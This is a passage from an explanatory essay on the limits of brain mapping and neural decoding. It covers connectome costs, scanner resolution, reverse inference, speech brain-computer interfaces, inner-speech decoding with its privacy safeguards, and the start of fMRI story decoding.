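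Experts then have to check the tracing, which took more than 3.5 hours per neuron in the human sample. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years, and probably more, because most neurons in a thin slab have lost long branches that a reviewer would have to follow in a whole brain. In the MICrONS data, thoroughly tracing about 1,500 neurons took more than a million manual corrections, according to E11 Bio (2025), a research organisation that develops mapping methods. That is about 700 per neuron, close to the figure for human cells. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to check.

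AI is already reducing this second cost. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing methods have cut key error rates at least tenfold, so that checking a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it. E11 Bio is trying to avoid most of the checking by barcoding each neuron with its own combination of proteins. Software can then match two pieces of a cell even if the slices between them are damaged. E11 Bio also swells the tissue in a gel so that cheaper light microscopes can show fine detail. In 2024 it expected to reduce the cost of mapping a whole brain at least a hundredfold. However, barcoding generally relies on viruses to carry genes into the neurons while the animal is alive, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain beforehand. A recent virus of this type, given through the bloodstream, reaches only 5–20% of cells.

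The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. I'd be cautious about extending the trend that far, because much of the fall came from automating human work, and imaging the brain would still take an enormous amount of time. A mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is a far more realistic target for the next decade.

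### What a wiring map leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test of how much we can learn from a wiring map, because it has only about 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring map for decades. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues genetically altered worms so that light would activate their neurons. They activated one neuron at a time and watched how others in the head responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons this way, including the strength of each effect and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

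The results differed from the predictions of models based on the worm's anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from signals that travel outside synapses. Neurons release small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells the neuron doesn't touch. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combined data on anatomy, gene activity and which molecules bind to which receptors to make a draft map of these signals. The map shows a dense second network that is missing from the synaptic wiring map.

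Electron microscope images also show little about how strong a synapse was at the time of death. The size of a synapse and the number of synapses between two cells are clues, but strength also depends on which receptors are present and how many, and stained membranes don't show this. *In Silico* adds that differences in ion channels, direct electrical junctions between cells and neuromodulators can all change what a circuit does, so two brains with the same wiring might behave differently. Newer methods can label some of the molecules that these images don't show, but so far only in small samples.

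A wiring map can still be very informative. Zanichelli and colleagues describe computer models of the fruit fly, built from its connectome, that correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Flies share these instincts, so researchers can check the models against experiments on many other flies. A memory of a particular conversation exists in only one person, so researchers would have no other brain to check a model of it against.

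### Reading a memory from structure

Nobody has read a specific memory from human synapses, in a living person or in preserved tissue, and nobody seems to have done it in a mouse either. Researchers have planted memories in mice by activating neurons, but this didn't require working out what information any synapse stored.

There are good reasons to think the information is there. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient's long-term memories survive. These memories must depend on something more lasting than spikes. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* cites an experiment in which worms still showed learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and no one has independently replicated it. If the result holds up, it shows that a frozen nervous system can keep a memory, but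 the researchers could detect the memory only by reviving the worms.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths. Respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions, with chemicals that fix its structure and then deep cooling, would retain enough information to decode at least some memories in theory. The median estimate was 41%.

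The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so this median does not reflect moderate agreement. The median answer was 30% among specialists in memory storage and 50% among other neuroscientists, but this difference could be due to chance. When asked what someone might need besides a static map, 47% chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

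I'd treat the numbers as a rough indication of opinion. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied, and one of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people after death. But the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on preservation had no special reason to reply.

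The respondents also estimated when someone would first build a computer copy of a whole brain accurate enough to behave like the original. The median year was 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, with a 10% chance of a human copy by 2075. They answered in late 2024, so their estimates don't reflect later progress in AI. More optimistically, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human brain simulation is probably a few decades away.

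Suppose a dead man's family had a perfect map of his brain and wanted to use it to find his computer password. They would first have to find the synapses that store the password, which might be spread over several regions, among more than a hundred trillion. Then they would need to know how a pattern of synapses corresponds to letters and numbers. Biologists can read a gene because they know which three-letter sequences of DNA stand for which building blocks of a protein, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have not agreed on any equivalent for memory.

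## Imaging the whole brain from outside the skull

Healthy people rarely have electrodes in their brains, so claims about reading their minds usually rest on data from scanners and sensors outside the skull. These devices can cover the whole brain or much of its surface at once, but each measurement combines the activity of many thousands of neurons. Some methods measure the brain's blood supply, and others its electric and magnetic fields.

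### Following the blood

In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a person lies inside a magnet tens of thousands of times stronger than the Earth's field. Hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water tend to line up with the magnet. A radio pulse tips them over, and for a few tens of milliseconds they give off their own radio signal, which fades as they fall out of step. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, becomes weakly magnetic once it has given up its oxygen. Oxygen-poor blood therefore weakens the signal, because its haemoglobin disturbs the field around it and nearby nuclei fall out of step sooner, as The Scientist's *Demystifying BOLD fMRI Data* explains.

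The fMRI signal, called BOLD for "blood-oxygen-level-dependent", usually rises where neurons are active. Active neurons use up oxygen, which lowers the signal, but nearby vessels widen and bring in more fresh blood than the neurons need. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured blood flow, oxygen use and the BOLD signal separately in 40 people doing arithmetic. Where the signal rose, blood flow went up by 6.5%, oxygen use by 3.1% and the signal itself by only 0.37%. Breathing, heartbeats and head movements can easily hide a change that small, so researchers usually average over many repetitions.

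Near-infrared imaging measures the same response without a magnet. A cap shines light through the scalp, and detectors about three centimetres from each light source pick up the little that scatters back. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor haemoglobin absorb different wavelengths, so the returning light shows how the balance between them has changed. The light reaches only the outer part of the cortex, and blood flow in the scalp can look like brain activity.

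Ultrasound imaging detects echoes from moving red blood cells and can show changes in very small vessels several centimetres deep. But an adult's skull absorbs and distorts the sound. In 2024, Claire Rabut and colleagues imaged the brain of a man while he played a video game and the guitar. Surgeons had previously replaced part of his skull with a plastic plate that lets ultrasound through. Most adults would still need surgery before detailed ultrasound imaging.

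### What one voxel contains

An fMRI scan divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that each get one value. A common size is a cube two millimetres wide, which has a volume of 8 cubic millimetres. At the density of human temporal cortex, about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, it contains

8 × 25,700 ≈ 206,000 neurons

Other brain areas have more densely packed neurons. In *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026) estimate that a cube 0.35 millimetres wide can contain up to about 2,000 neurons. At that density, a cube 2 millimetres wide would contain about 370,000.

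If the 206,000 neurons in the voxel each fire once a second on average and the scanner takes an image every two seconds, they produce about 400,000 spikes between images. Researchers can't tell from the voxel's value which neurons fired or in what order. If half the neurons speed up and the other half slow down, the value may hardly change.

A spike lasts a millisecond, while the blood response to a flash of light peaks about five seconds after the flash and takes another ten seconds or more to settle. A faster scanner would sample this response more often but wouldn't speed it up. Large veins also carry the blood away from the active neurons, so the strongest signal can appear nearer the surface of the cortex than its source.

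A whole brain still contains about 150,000 voxels of this size. Neurons with similar roles often lie near one another, so different pictures or sentences can produce different patterns across many voxels. fMRI decoders rely on these patterns.

### Following electric and magnetic fields

Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure electrical activity without the delay of a blood-flow response. The signal comes mostly from currents in neurons' receiving branches when their synapses are active, since spikes are too brief to add up well at a distance. One neuron's current is too weak to detect from outside the skull, but many cortical neurons lie side by side and point the same way, so their fields add up when tens of thousands of them receive input together.

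EEG electrodes on the scalp measure the resulting voltage, typically tens of millionths of a volt. The skull conducts electricity poorly and spreads this voltage out, which blurs the picture. The skull hardly affects the magnetic field that MEG sensors measure, but that field is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so MEG needs a shielded room. Both methods can take a reading about every millisecond, according to *The SESAMEEG package*.

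Their main weakness is location. *Structured noise champagne* notes that researchers typically have a few hundred sensors and thousands of places where the activity could be. A made-up case with two sensors and three sources shows the difficulty:

sensor A = *s*₁ + *s*₂

sensor B = *s*₂ + *s*₃

Suppose both sensors read 5. The middle source could have a strength of 5 and the outer two 0, or the outer two could have 5 each and the middle one 0. Strengths of 2, 3 and 2 also fit, as do infinitely many other combinations.

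A third sensor could settle this case, but for a real head, even a perfect recording of the fields all around it would not determine the currents inside (*BrainOmni*, 2025), because some currents cancel out or leave no trace outside. In a perfectly spherical head, for example, a current pointing straight towards or away from the centre doesn't change the MEG reading (*Biomagnetism*). EEG does pick up such a current, so recording with both methods removes some of the ambiguity.

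Researchers must add an assumption to get a single answer. For epileptic discharges and the earliest responses to a sound or touch, they may assume one or a few small sources, according to *Exploring Brain Networks Using Noninvasive Electrophysiological Measurements* (2026). If they assume one source, the answer to the puzzle is 0, 5 and 0. Another common method chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which here is about 1.7, 3.3 and 1.7. This spreads the activity over three places even if only the middle one was active.

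An estimated location of brain activity is doubtful if it moves when researchers change the assumption behind it or add a little noise to the data. In epilepsy patients, doctors can sometimes check the estimate with electrodes inside the brain. A decoder can work directly from the sensor readings without estimating a location, but it cannot separate two mental states that produce the same readings.

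### How the methods compare

The figures below are approximate, because they depend on the equipment and on where in the brain the activity is.

| Method | Detail in space | Detail in time | Depth | Portability | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 1–3 mm, or 0.35 mm at best | Seconds | Whole brain | Fixed; the magnet weighs several tonnes | Lie still in a narrow tube, free of unsafe metal |
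| EEG | About 1–5 cm | Milliseconds | Mostly cortex | Wearable | Wear electrodes and limit blinking and jaw movements |
| MEG | About 0.5–2 cm | Milliseconds | Mostly cortex | Needs a shielded room | Keep the head still, or wear a sensor helmet |
| Near-infrared light | About 1–3 cm | Seconds | Outer cortex | Wearable | Wear a cap and limit movement |
| Ultrasound | About 0.1–0.5 mm | Images in under a second, but the blood takes seconds | Several centimetres | Small probe | Usually an opening or a special plate in an adult's skull |

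All five methods need equipment on or around the head, so none of them can image a stranger's brain from across a room. An unwilling person can also spoil a recording. Moving the head blurs an fMRI scan, and clenching the jaw produces voltages that can swamp an EEG. Wearable EEG is the easiest method to use on many people, but it is among the least precise at locating brain activity.

### The strongest scanners

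A stronger magnet gives a stronger signal, which allows smaller voxels. Hospital scanners usually have a field of 1.5 or 3 tesla. The strongest scanner in use on people is Iseult, an 11.7-tesla machine near Paris owned by the French research agency CEA. Its first images of living brains showed anatomy, not activity. They had pixels 0.2 millimetres wide in slices 1 millimetre thick, and each set took about four minutes, according to CEA's *world premiere living brain imaged with unrivaled clarity*.

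The first functional images from Iseult were coarser. In *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, Obriot, Amor and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole brains of four people with 1.2-millimetre voxels, taking an image every 2.12 seconds. In earlier attempts with two volunteers, researchers had failed to find the default mode network, a group of areas that usually show up clearly when a person rests. To get usable data, the team had to reduce vibrations in the machine and correct for head movements during the scan.

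The finest functional images cover only part of the brain. Knudsen and colleagues used a 10.5-tesla scanner and 0.35-millimetre voxels to image the visual cortex of four people watching flashing checkerboards. They found that activity peaked in the middle layer of the cortex, where signals from the eyes arrive. When they scanned one of the participants at 7 tesla with 0.8-millimetre voxels, a more typical size for this work, they could not see the peak.

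Such fine detail is easily lost. When the team deliberately misplaced the layers by about a quarter of a millimetre, in opposite directions in different slices, the measured pattern changed significantly. The expected peak also disappeared in two scanning runs when one person moved by more than two millimetres. Deeper areas are even harder to image in this detail. *Functional MRI of the Human Hippocampus at 10.5T* reports 0.5-millimetre voxels in the hippocampus, after 50 minutes of scanning for each of four people.

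Some announcements mention far smaller sizes. *Ultra-high gradient connectomics and microstructure MRI scanner*, for example, describes a machine that can estimate axon thickness to nearly a thousandth of a millimetre. Such estimates come from how water moves through tissue. They describe the axons in a voxel collectively and don't show single axons or their spikes.

Obriot and colleagues mention a project to build a 14-tesla scanner, so voxels will probably keep shrinking. But even the 0.35-millimetre voxels contain up to 2,000 neurons, and a stronger magnet does not make the blood respond sooner.

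### Inferring a mental state from an active area

A scan can be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Suppose that frightened people usually show activity in a certain area, and a man in a scanner shows activity there. It does not follow that he is frightened, because the same area may respond to many other things. The psychologist Russell Poldrack called this kind of argument "reverse inference" in 2006 and used Bayes' rule to measure how strong it is:

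odds of the state = (prior odds of the state) × P(activity, given the state) / P(activity, given any other state)

Poldrack tested how well activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with speech, indicates that a person is using language. In a database of published imaging experiments, the area was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that did not. Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that a comparison involved language by about 2.3. Someone who initially put the probability at 50% should raise it only to 69%, even though this is one of the best-known links between a brain area and a function.

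In 2011 the *New York Times* published an article by Martin Lindstrom, a marketing consultant who had scanned 16 people while they saw or heard an iPhone. He found activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and concluded that they loved their phones. Poldrack and 44 other scientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making it is linked more often to negative feelings than to positive feelings.

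Readers can recognize such claims because they name a brain area and a feeling but don't report how often the area is active in other states. A decoder tested on several mental states is better evidence, since its error rate shows how often it confuses them. But the error rate covers only the states in the test, so a decoder that separates fear from calm may still classify excitement as fear.

### Inferring ability or personality from a scan

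Another claim is that a brain scan can show how intelligent, anxious or outgoing a person is. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, tested such links with data from about 50,000 people. They compared features such as the thickness of the cortex, or how closely activity in two areas rises and falls together, with scores for mental ability and mental health.

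In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Only the top 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that was replicated in a second sample was 0.16. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.16 would let someone correctly guess which of two people has the higher score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

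The typical imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that at that size, chance alone can shift a correlation by up to about 0.5 in either direction, so two teams could study the same link and reach opposite conclusions. Journals also tend to publish striking results, so small studies that find strong links by chance get undue attention. With fewer than 500 people, only around 5% of significant links appeared again in a second sample of the same size, and this rose to only 25% with nearly 2,000 people.

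Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, agreed about single features but defended models that combine many of them. They argued that researchers should test such models on people whose data weren't used to fit them. When tested on the same people it was fitted to, a model still seemed to predict randomly shuffled scores with a correlation of about 0.5. With separate test data and a better algorithm, 75 to 500 people were enough for repeatable results on five of six traits, which included age. The data came from young adults on a single high-quality scanner, so other studies may need more people.

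Longer scans also improve predictions. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025), a model fitted to 14-minute scans of 200 people predicted mental ability with a correlation of 0.33. Increasing the scans to 58 minutes raised this to 0.40, and increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45. At 0.45, someone could correctly guess which of two people scores higher about 65% of the time. That is useful for research, but an employer could compare two people much more accurately by giving them a test.

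The evidence is weaker for personality. *From big associations to big practices* cites a study of 1,107 people that found no significant relationship between the five main personality traits and several measures of brain structure, and a review that reached a similar conclusion. Patterns of brain activity may reveal more about personality than structure does, but a company that claims to read personality from a scan should show that its method works on a large group of people whose data wasn't used to develop it.

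These findings concern differences between people. Changes within one person can be much easier to detect, because each person serves as their own comparison. Spisak and colleagues point to a model of physical pain fitted to only 20 people that worked well in more than 600 others. A scan could therefore reliably distinguish pain from no pain while revealing very little about whether someone is generally anxious.

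### Whether a stronger blood signal means more activity

In December 2025, Epp and colleagues challenged the usual reading of the fMRI signal. They estimated oxygen use in each voxel during arithmetic and compared it with the BOLD signal. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use and the BOLD signal moved in opposite directions. The share was 31% among voxels where the signal rose and 66% among those where it fell.

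Such a mismatch is physically possible. If neurons use 23% more oxygen but blood flow rises by only about 5%, a standard model predicts that the signal will fall by 1.3%, even though the neurons are working harder. Epp and colleagues argued that the tissue in many voxels meets extra demand by taking more oxygen from the blood it already receives. They also found that in voxels where the signal rose when people recalled their own past and fell during arithmetic, average oxygen use rose during both tasks.

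But oxygen use is hard to estimate. The team combined several scans, each with its own errors, and classified most voxels by the group average. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (Goltermann, Huth and Büchel, 2026) reanalysed the data from 38 of the participants. The estimates varied so much between people that 77.2% of the voxels showed no reliable change in oxygen use. Oxygen use clearly changed in the same direction as the signal in 17.4% of voxels and in the opposite direction in 5.4%. Huth had also simulated voxels where the two always moved together, and moderate noise made them seem to move in opposite directions in about 40% of those voxels.

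In the reanalysis, oxygen use clearly rose in 26% of the voxels where the BOLD signal rose, and clearly fell in only 0.4%. Where the signal fell, oxygen use clearly fell in 1.7% of voxels and clearly rose in 14.6%. One of the paper's reviewers warned that the remaining voxels can't count as agreement, because their oxygen use may not have changed, or the study may have been too small to detect a change. Even so, the 40% figure is probably much too high. Researchers still have good reason to distrust a claim, based on a fall in BOLD signal, that an area "switched off".

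Researchers can check such a claim by measuring blood flow and oxygen use separately, preferably using PET with radioactive oxygen, which is more accurate than the MRI estimates. The dispute matters less for decoders, because a decoder can use a drop in the signal that reliably accompanies a certain picture, whether the neurons in that voxel became more or less active.

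## Decoding speech from implanted electrodes

The most accurate language decoders use electrodes in the brain to decode speech that a paralysed person is trying to produce. They are a type of brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns recorded brain activity into text or commands. Many users have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. Their brains still send signals for speaking, but their lips, tongue and larynx no longer respond well enough for strangers to understand what they say.

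### From attempted speech to text

A speech BCI needs training examples in which researchers know what the person was trying to say. Pat Bennett, a woman with ALS, provided them by following prompts on a screen. Surgeons at Stanford implanted four electrode arrays in her brain in 2022, and she then completed about 25 four-hour training sessions (Goldman, 2023, *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person's intended words to computer screen*). In each session she tried to repeat 260 to 480 sentences from recorded telephone conversations.

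*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a more accurate system, which researchers at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) built for a man with ALS known as T15. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls the mouth and throat. Every 20 milliseconds, software counts the likely spikes at each electrode and measures the signal's strength at the frequencies typical of spikes, which gives 512 numbers. The software doesn't sort the spikes into single units, because working out what T15 is saying doesn't require identifying which cell fired.

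A neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 phonemes, or distinct sounds, of American English, and updates them every 80 milliseconds. It also gives probabilities for silence and for a "blank", which means no new sound has started. Nobody knows exactly when T15 attempted each sound in a training sentence, so the training method adds up the probabilities of all possible timings. For the word "cat", the outputs "K K blank A T" and "blank K A A T" both reduce to "K A T", so both count as correct.

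A language model then chooses the words. It has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow one another, and it searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the phonemes and ordinary English. Suppose a man has said "We were chased by a", and the electrodes slightly favour "pear" over "bear", by 3 to 2. If the language model rates "bear" 300 times as likely after those words, then

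odds of "bear" = (odds from the electrodes) × (odds from the language model) = 2/3 × 300 = 200

and the screen will show "bear". It will also show "bear" if the man is making a joke about a pear.

Words appear on the screen while T15 is speaking. When he stops, a larger language model re-ranks the most likely sentences, and the final version usually takes about two seconds to appear. He can then correct it, rate its accuracy and have a synthetic voice read it aloud.

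The same attempted word produces slightly different signals from one day to the next, so the decoder learns a separate correction for each day and continues training in the background while T15 uses it. An update takes effect only if it improves accuracy on sentences held back for testing. T15 therefore needs no more than 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day, and often none.

### How much the language model contributes

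Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the intended sentence

Bennett's system had an error rate of 9.1% when both her sentences and the language model were limited to a 50-word vocabulary, and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. A small vocabulary makes the task much easier, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the vocabulary size.

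Several groups have tested how well decoders do with less help. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, used no separate language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. The most common mistake was putting the boundaries between words in the wrong place. *iPhoneme* (2026) reports a decoder that got 92.1% of phonemes right in T15's recordings but only 73.4% of words. Its language model covered only which sounds tend to follow one another. If each phoneme has a 92.1% chance of being right, independently of the others, a word with four phonemes will be entirely right

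0.921⁴ ≈ 72%

of the time, which is close to the actual result.

*Decoding the decoder* (2026) describes a network that produced words directly, with an error rate of 25.6%. Generating several candidate sentences and rescoring them reduced the error rate to 19.4%. The best published system in the paper's comparison used language models much more heavily and combined several decoders, reaching 5.77%. The systems differ in other ways too, but the electrodes seem to provide enough information to decode roughly three words in four, with knowledge of English supplying much of the rest.

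However, the language model also tends to turn decoding errors into fluent sentences. T15 rated the output "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct", his label for a sentence with more than one wrong word but at least about two-thirds right. A reader can't tell from the sentence which words he meant. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that a brain decoder's transcript is accurate, and anyone judging one needs to know how the researchers checked it.

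### Accuracy in the laboratory and at home

Speech BCIs have improved quickly. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a system from 2021 had a median error rate of 25.6% with a 50-word vocabulary, at about 15 words a minute. Two years later, Bennett's system had a similar error rate with a 125,000-word vocabulary, at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that T15's error rate was 9.8% in his first large-vocabulary test and later fell to 2.5%. His newest decoder has an error rate of 0.8% on prompted words.

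T15 also uses the system at home without researchers present. Over nearly two years he ran it for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time, and produced almost two million words at an average of 56 words a minute. He had managed about seven words a minute with the help of expert interpreters. He uses the BCI to talk with family and friends, and has kept a full-time job.

T15's accuracy at home is lower than in the prompted tests. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% as completely correct and 26.1% as mostly correct, and corrected another 12.9% himself. Together these make up the 92% that the researchers report as "at least mostly correct". The average sentence had 10.7 words, so at 99.2% accuracy per word, about 92% of sentences would have no errors. If only 53.3% were completely correct, accuracy was roughly 94% per word, though this estimate ignores that errors cluster and sentences vary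 in length.

Several factors probably explain the gap. T15 gets tired, and he often runs several sentences together, which gives more chances for error. Most of his home use also came before the newest decoder. And he gradually switched from voicing his words to mouthing them, which is faster and takes less effort but is harder to decode. In prompted tests, he reached over 99% accuracy at 31 words a minute when he voiced his words and 96.5% at 50 when he mouthed them. The researchers call mouthing "silent speech", but he is still moving his face, so decoding it is not the same as recording his private thoughts.

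Text leaves out tone of voice and makes it hard to interrupt. The UC Davis team has also turned brain signals directly into sound, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94%, and that a second participant, a 58-year-old trained singer, sang a musical scale. Experts told the newspaper that the researchers still need to test the system in real time.

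T15's arrays connect to a rack of computers by cables that pass through his skin. Paradromics has built an implant that sits entirely under the skin and transmits wirelessly. Its first user, a Michigan woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease, received it in June 2026. Paradromics says that by September she was choosing her own words and had talked to her grandchildren by telephone. The company quotes two answers that came out exactly as she intended but gives no error rate, so the implant's accuracy can't yet be compared with that of T15's.

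All of these users took part willingly in training. Training may become shorter, because brain activity during speech is similar enough across people for researchers to align and pool it. In a study of patients who were awake during brain surgery, a working decoder needed as little as five minutes of recordings from a new patient, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech*. But the patient still had to have electrodes on the brain and speak on request.

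### Inner speech

Many people talk to themselves silently while they remember a number, read or plan what to say. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether speech BCIs can decode this inner speech. Their four participants were a woman paralysed by a stroke, a man with ALS who could move only his eyes, T15 and the Stanford participant.

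The researchers first compared neural activity for seven short words across several activities, including attempted speech, inner speech, listening and silent reading. Random guessing would identify 14.3% of the words. In the Stanford participant, a simple decoder identified 97.9% of words when she tried to say them aloud and 72.6% when she imagined saying them. Each word produced a similar pattern in both cases, but a weaker one for inner speech. Listening also produced recognisable patterns. In the woman with the stroke, the decoder identified 92.1% of the words she heard, compared with 80% of the words she tried to say.

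The researchers then gave three of the participants whole sentences to say in their heads, which a decoder interpreted in real time. The decoder had been trained on up to an hour of inner speech and on earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. The lowest was T15's, compared with 0.44% in his first test of attempted speech with the same number of words. Two participants also tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54% across three sessions. Each session tested only 15 to 29 sentences, so these figures are quite uncertain.

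These participants were cooperating, and the researchers knew the right answers. To get closer to private thought, the team designed tasks that might lead people to talk to themselves without being told to. In one, the Stanford participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The team could decode each of the three directions from activity in her speech area better than chance. They could not do so reliably when she had to remember only one arrow or copy a drawing made of three lines. She probably memorised the three arrows as words but the drawing as a picture. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to memorise arrows in words than when they asked her to picture them.

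In another task, T15 and the woman with the stroke counted shapes of a certain colour on a screen. The researchers ran the recordings through a decoder that could output only numbers and gave no preference to counting in order. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during each trial, which suggests that the decoder was picking up part of the count. With the ordinary language model, which could choose any word, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 numbers for T15 and 2.0 for the woman. It produced almost none during silent sentences, so it had detected the counting, though it missed most of the numbers.

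Finally, the researchers asked people to think about something personal, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when people were thinking in words than when they cleared their minds. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase, and the team chose not to publish it because they couldn't check it against what people had thought. A language model sometimes produces plausible phrases from noise, so these phrases are poor evidence that a decoder has read a thought. The difference in the number of words is more informative, but it shows only that a person was probably thinking in words, not which words.

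### Keeping inner speech out of the output

A BCI for attempted speech could reveal inner speech by accident. Kunz and colleagues found that decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. The team tested one safeguard for attempted-speech BCIs and another for BCIs designed to decode inner speech.

The first safeguard is to train the decoder to ignore inner speech. The researchers trained it on attempted sentences labelled with the correct phonemes and imagined sentences labelled "silence". This works partly because brain activity also reflects whether a person intends to move. The average activity across all seven words differs between attempted and inner speech, and Kunz and colleagues call the direction of this difference the "motor-intent" dimension. When they removed it from the data, their decoder still recognised words about as well but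 more often confused attempted words with imagined ones. The man who could move only his eyes showed the same difference, so it doesn't depend on visible movement.

In tests on existing recordings, the retrained decoder handled attempted speech as well as before and produced very little output during inner speech. The team has not yet tried it in real time.

The second safeguard is a keyword that the user says silently to unlock the decoder. In real-time tests with the Stanford participant, the system correctly recognised whether she had used the keyword 98.75% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 93.2% to nearly 100%. This is promising, but a device running all day would have many more chances to unlock by mistake than it would in a short experiment.

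Both safeguards protect a user from a BCI that reveals too much by accident. They give far less protection against whoever controls the software, because the recordings still contain signs of inner speech. An operator could remove the keyword, or save the recordings and run a different decoder on them later. T15's system normally saves his data to train future decoders, but he can switch on a privacy mode that prevents this, so even the researchers can't analyse what he said. A user has to trust that such a setting works, or have someone independent check it.

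### Why beliefs and plans are harder to decode

In July 2026, Neuroscience News reported on an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Ignacio Saez, a neuroscientist at Mount Sinai, who argues that decoding thought is vastly different from decoding movement. Movement involves a compact, stable and well-mapped patch of the brain, he notes, whereas attention, memory and emotion involve networks spread over many regions. He concludes that BCIs for cognitive disorders will need a different approach from those for paralysis. The article draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show how accurately anyone can decode a thought, but it helps explain why a few small arrays are enough for speech.

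Speech is also easier to decode because every English sentence uses the same 39 or so phonemes, and a participant can repeat each of them thousands of times in training. A decoder trained on these phonemes can then recognise sentences that were not in its training data. Neuroscientists have no comparable list of parts for beliefs or plans. A man may plan to leave his wife only once, and the plan may change from week to week, which would leave few consistent examples for training a decoder.

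Correct training labels are also much harder to get for beliefs than for attempted speech. Researchers can ask a woman to say "my bank is about to fail" and know which words she is attempting, but they can't make her believe the sentence by showing it on a screen. They could ask about her existing beliefs, but the labels would depend on her honesty, and the decoder might learn to recognise her preparing an answer instead of the belief itself.

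Inner speech is closer to private thought, but not identical to it. In the drawing experiment, the participant was clearly remembering something, but activity in her speech area didn't reliably show what. Kunz and colleagues suggest that much private thought may never form definite words, which could make it impossible to decode from the motor cortex. They also say that better recording technology might make it possible to decode whole sentences of free thought. Even a perfect transcript would leave some doubt about what the person believed or intended, because it would include words the person didn't mean, such as a murderer's confession that an actor was silently rehearsing.

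## Decoding words and images without surgery

Researchers have used scanners and sensors outside the head to recover the gist of a story someone hears, much of a sentence someone types, and the general content of a picture someone sees. But two studies in autumn 2026 found that an influential type of word decoder scored about as well on random noise as on brain recordings.

### The gist of a story from fMRI

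In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin described a decoder that turned fMRI scans into continuous text. Earlier non-invasive decoders had typically produced only single words or short phrases, according to Physics World. Three volunteers each spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories.

The blood response is so slow that each scan reflects over 20 words at once. It is very hard to separate them by working backwards from the scan. The team worked forwards instead, with a separate encoding model for each volunteer. The decoder builds up its text by repeating three steps:

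1. A language model suggests likely next words for several unfinished versions of the text.
2. The encoding model predicts the scan that each version would produce.
3. The software compares these predictions with the real scan and keeps the versions that match best.

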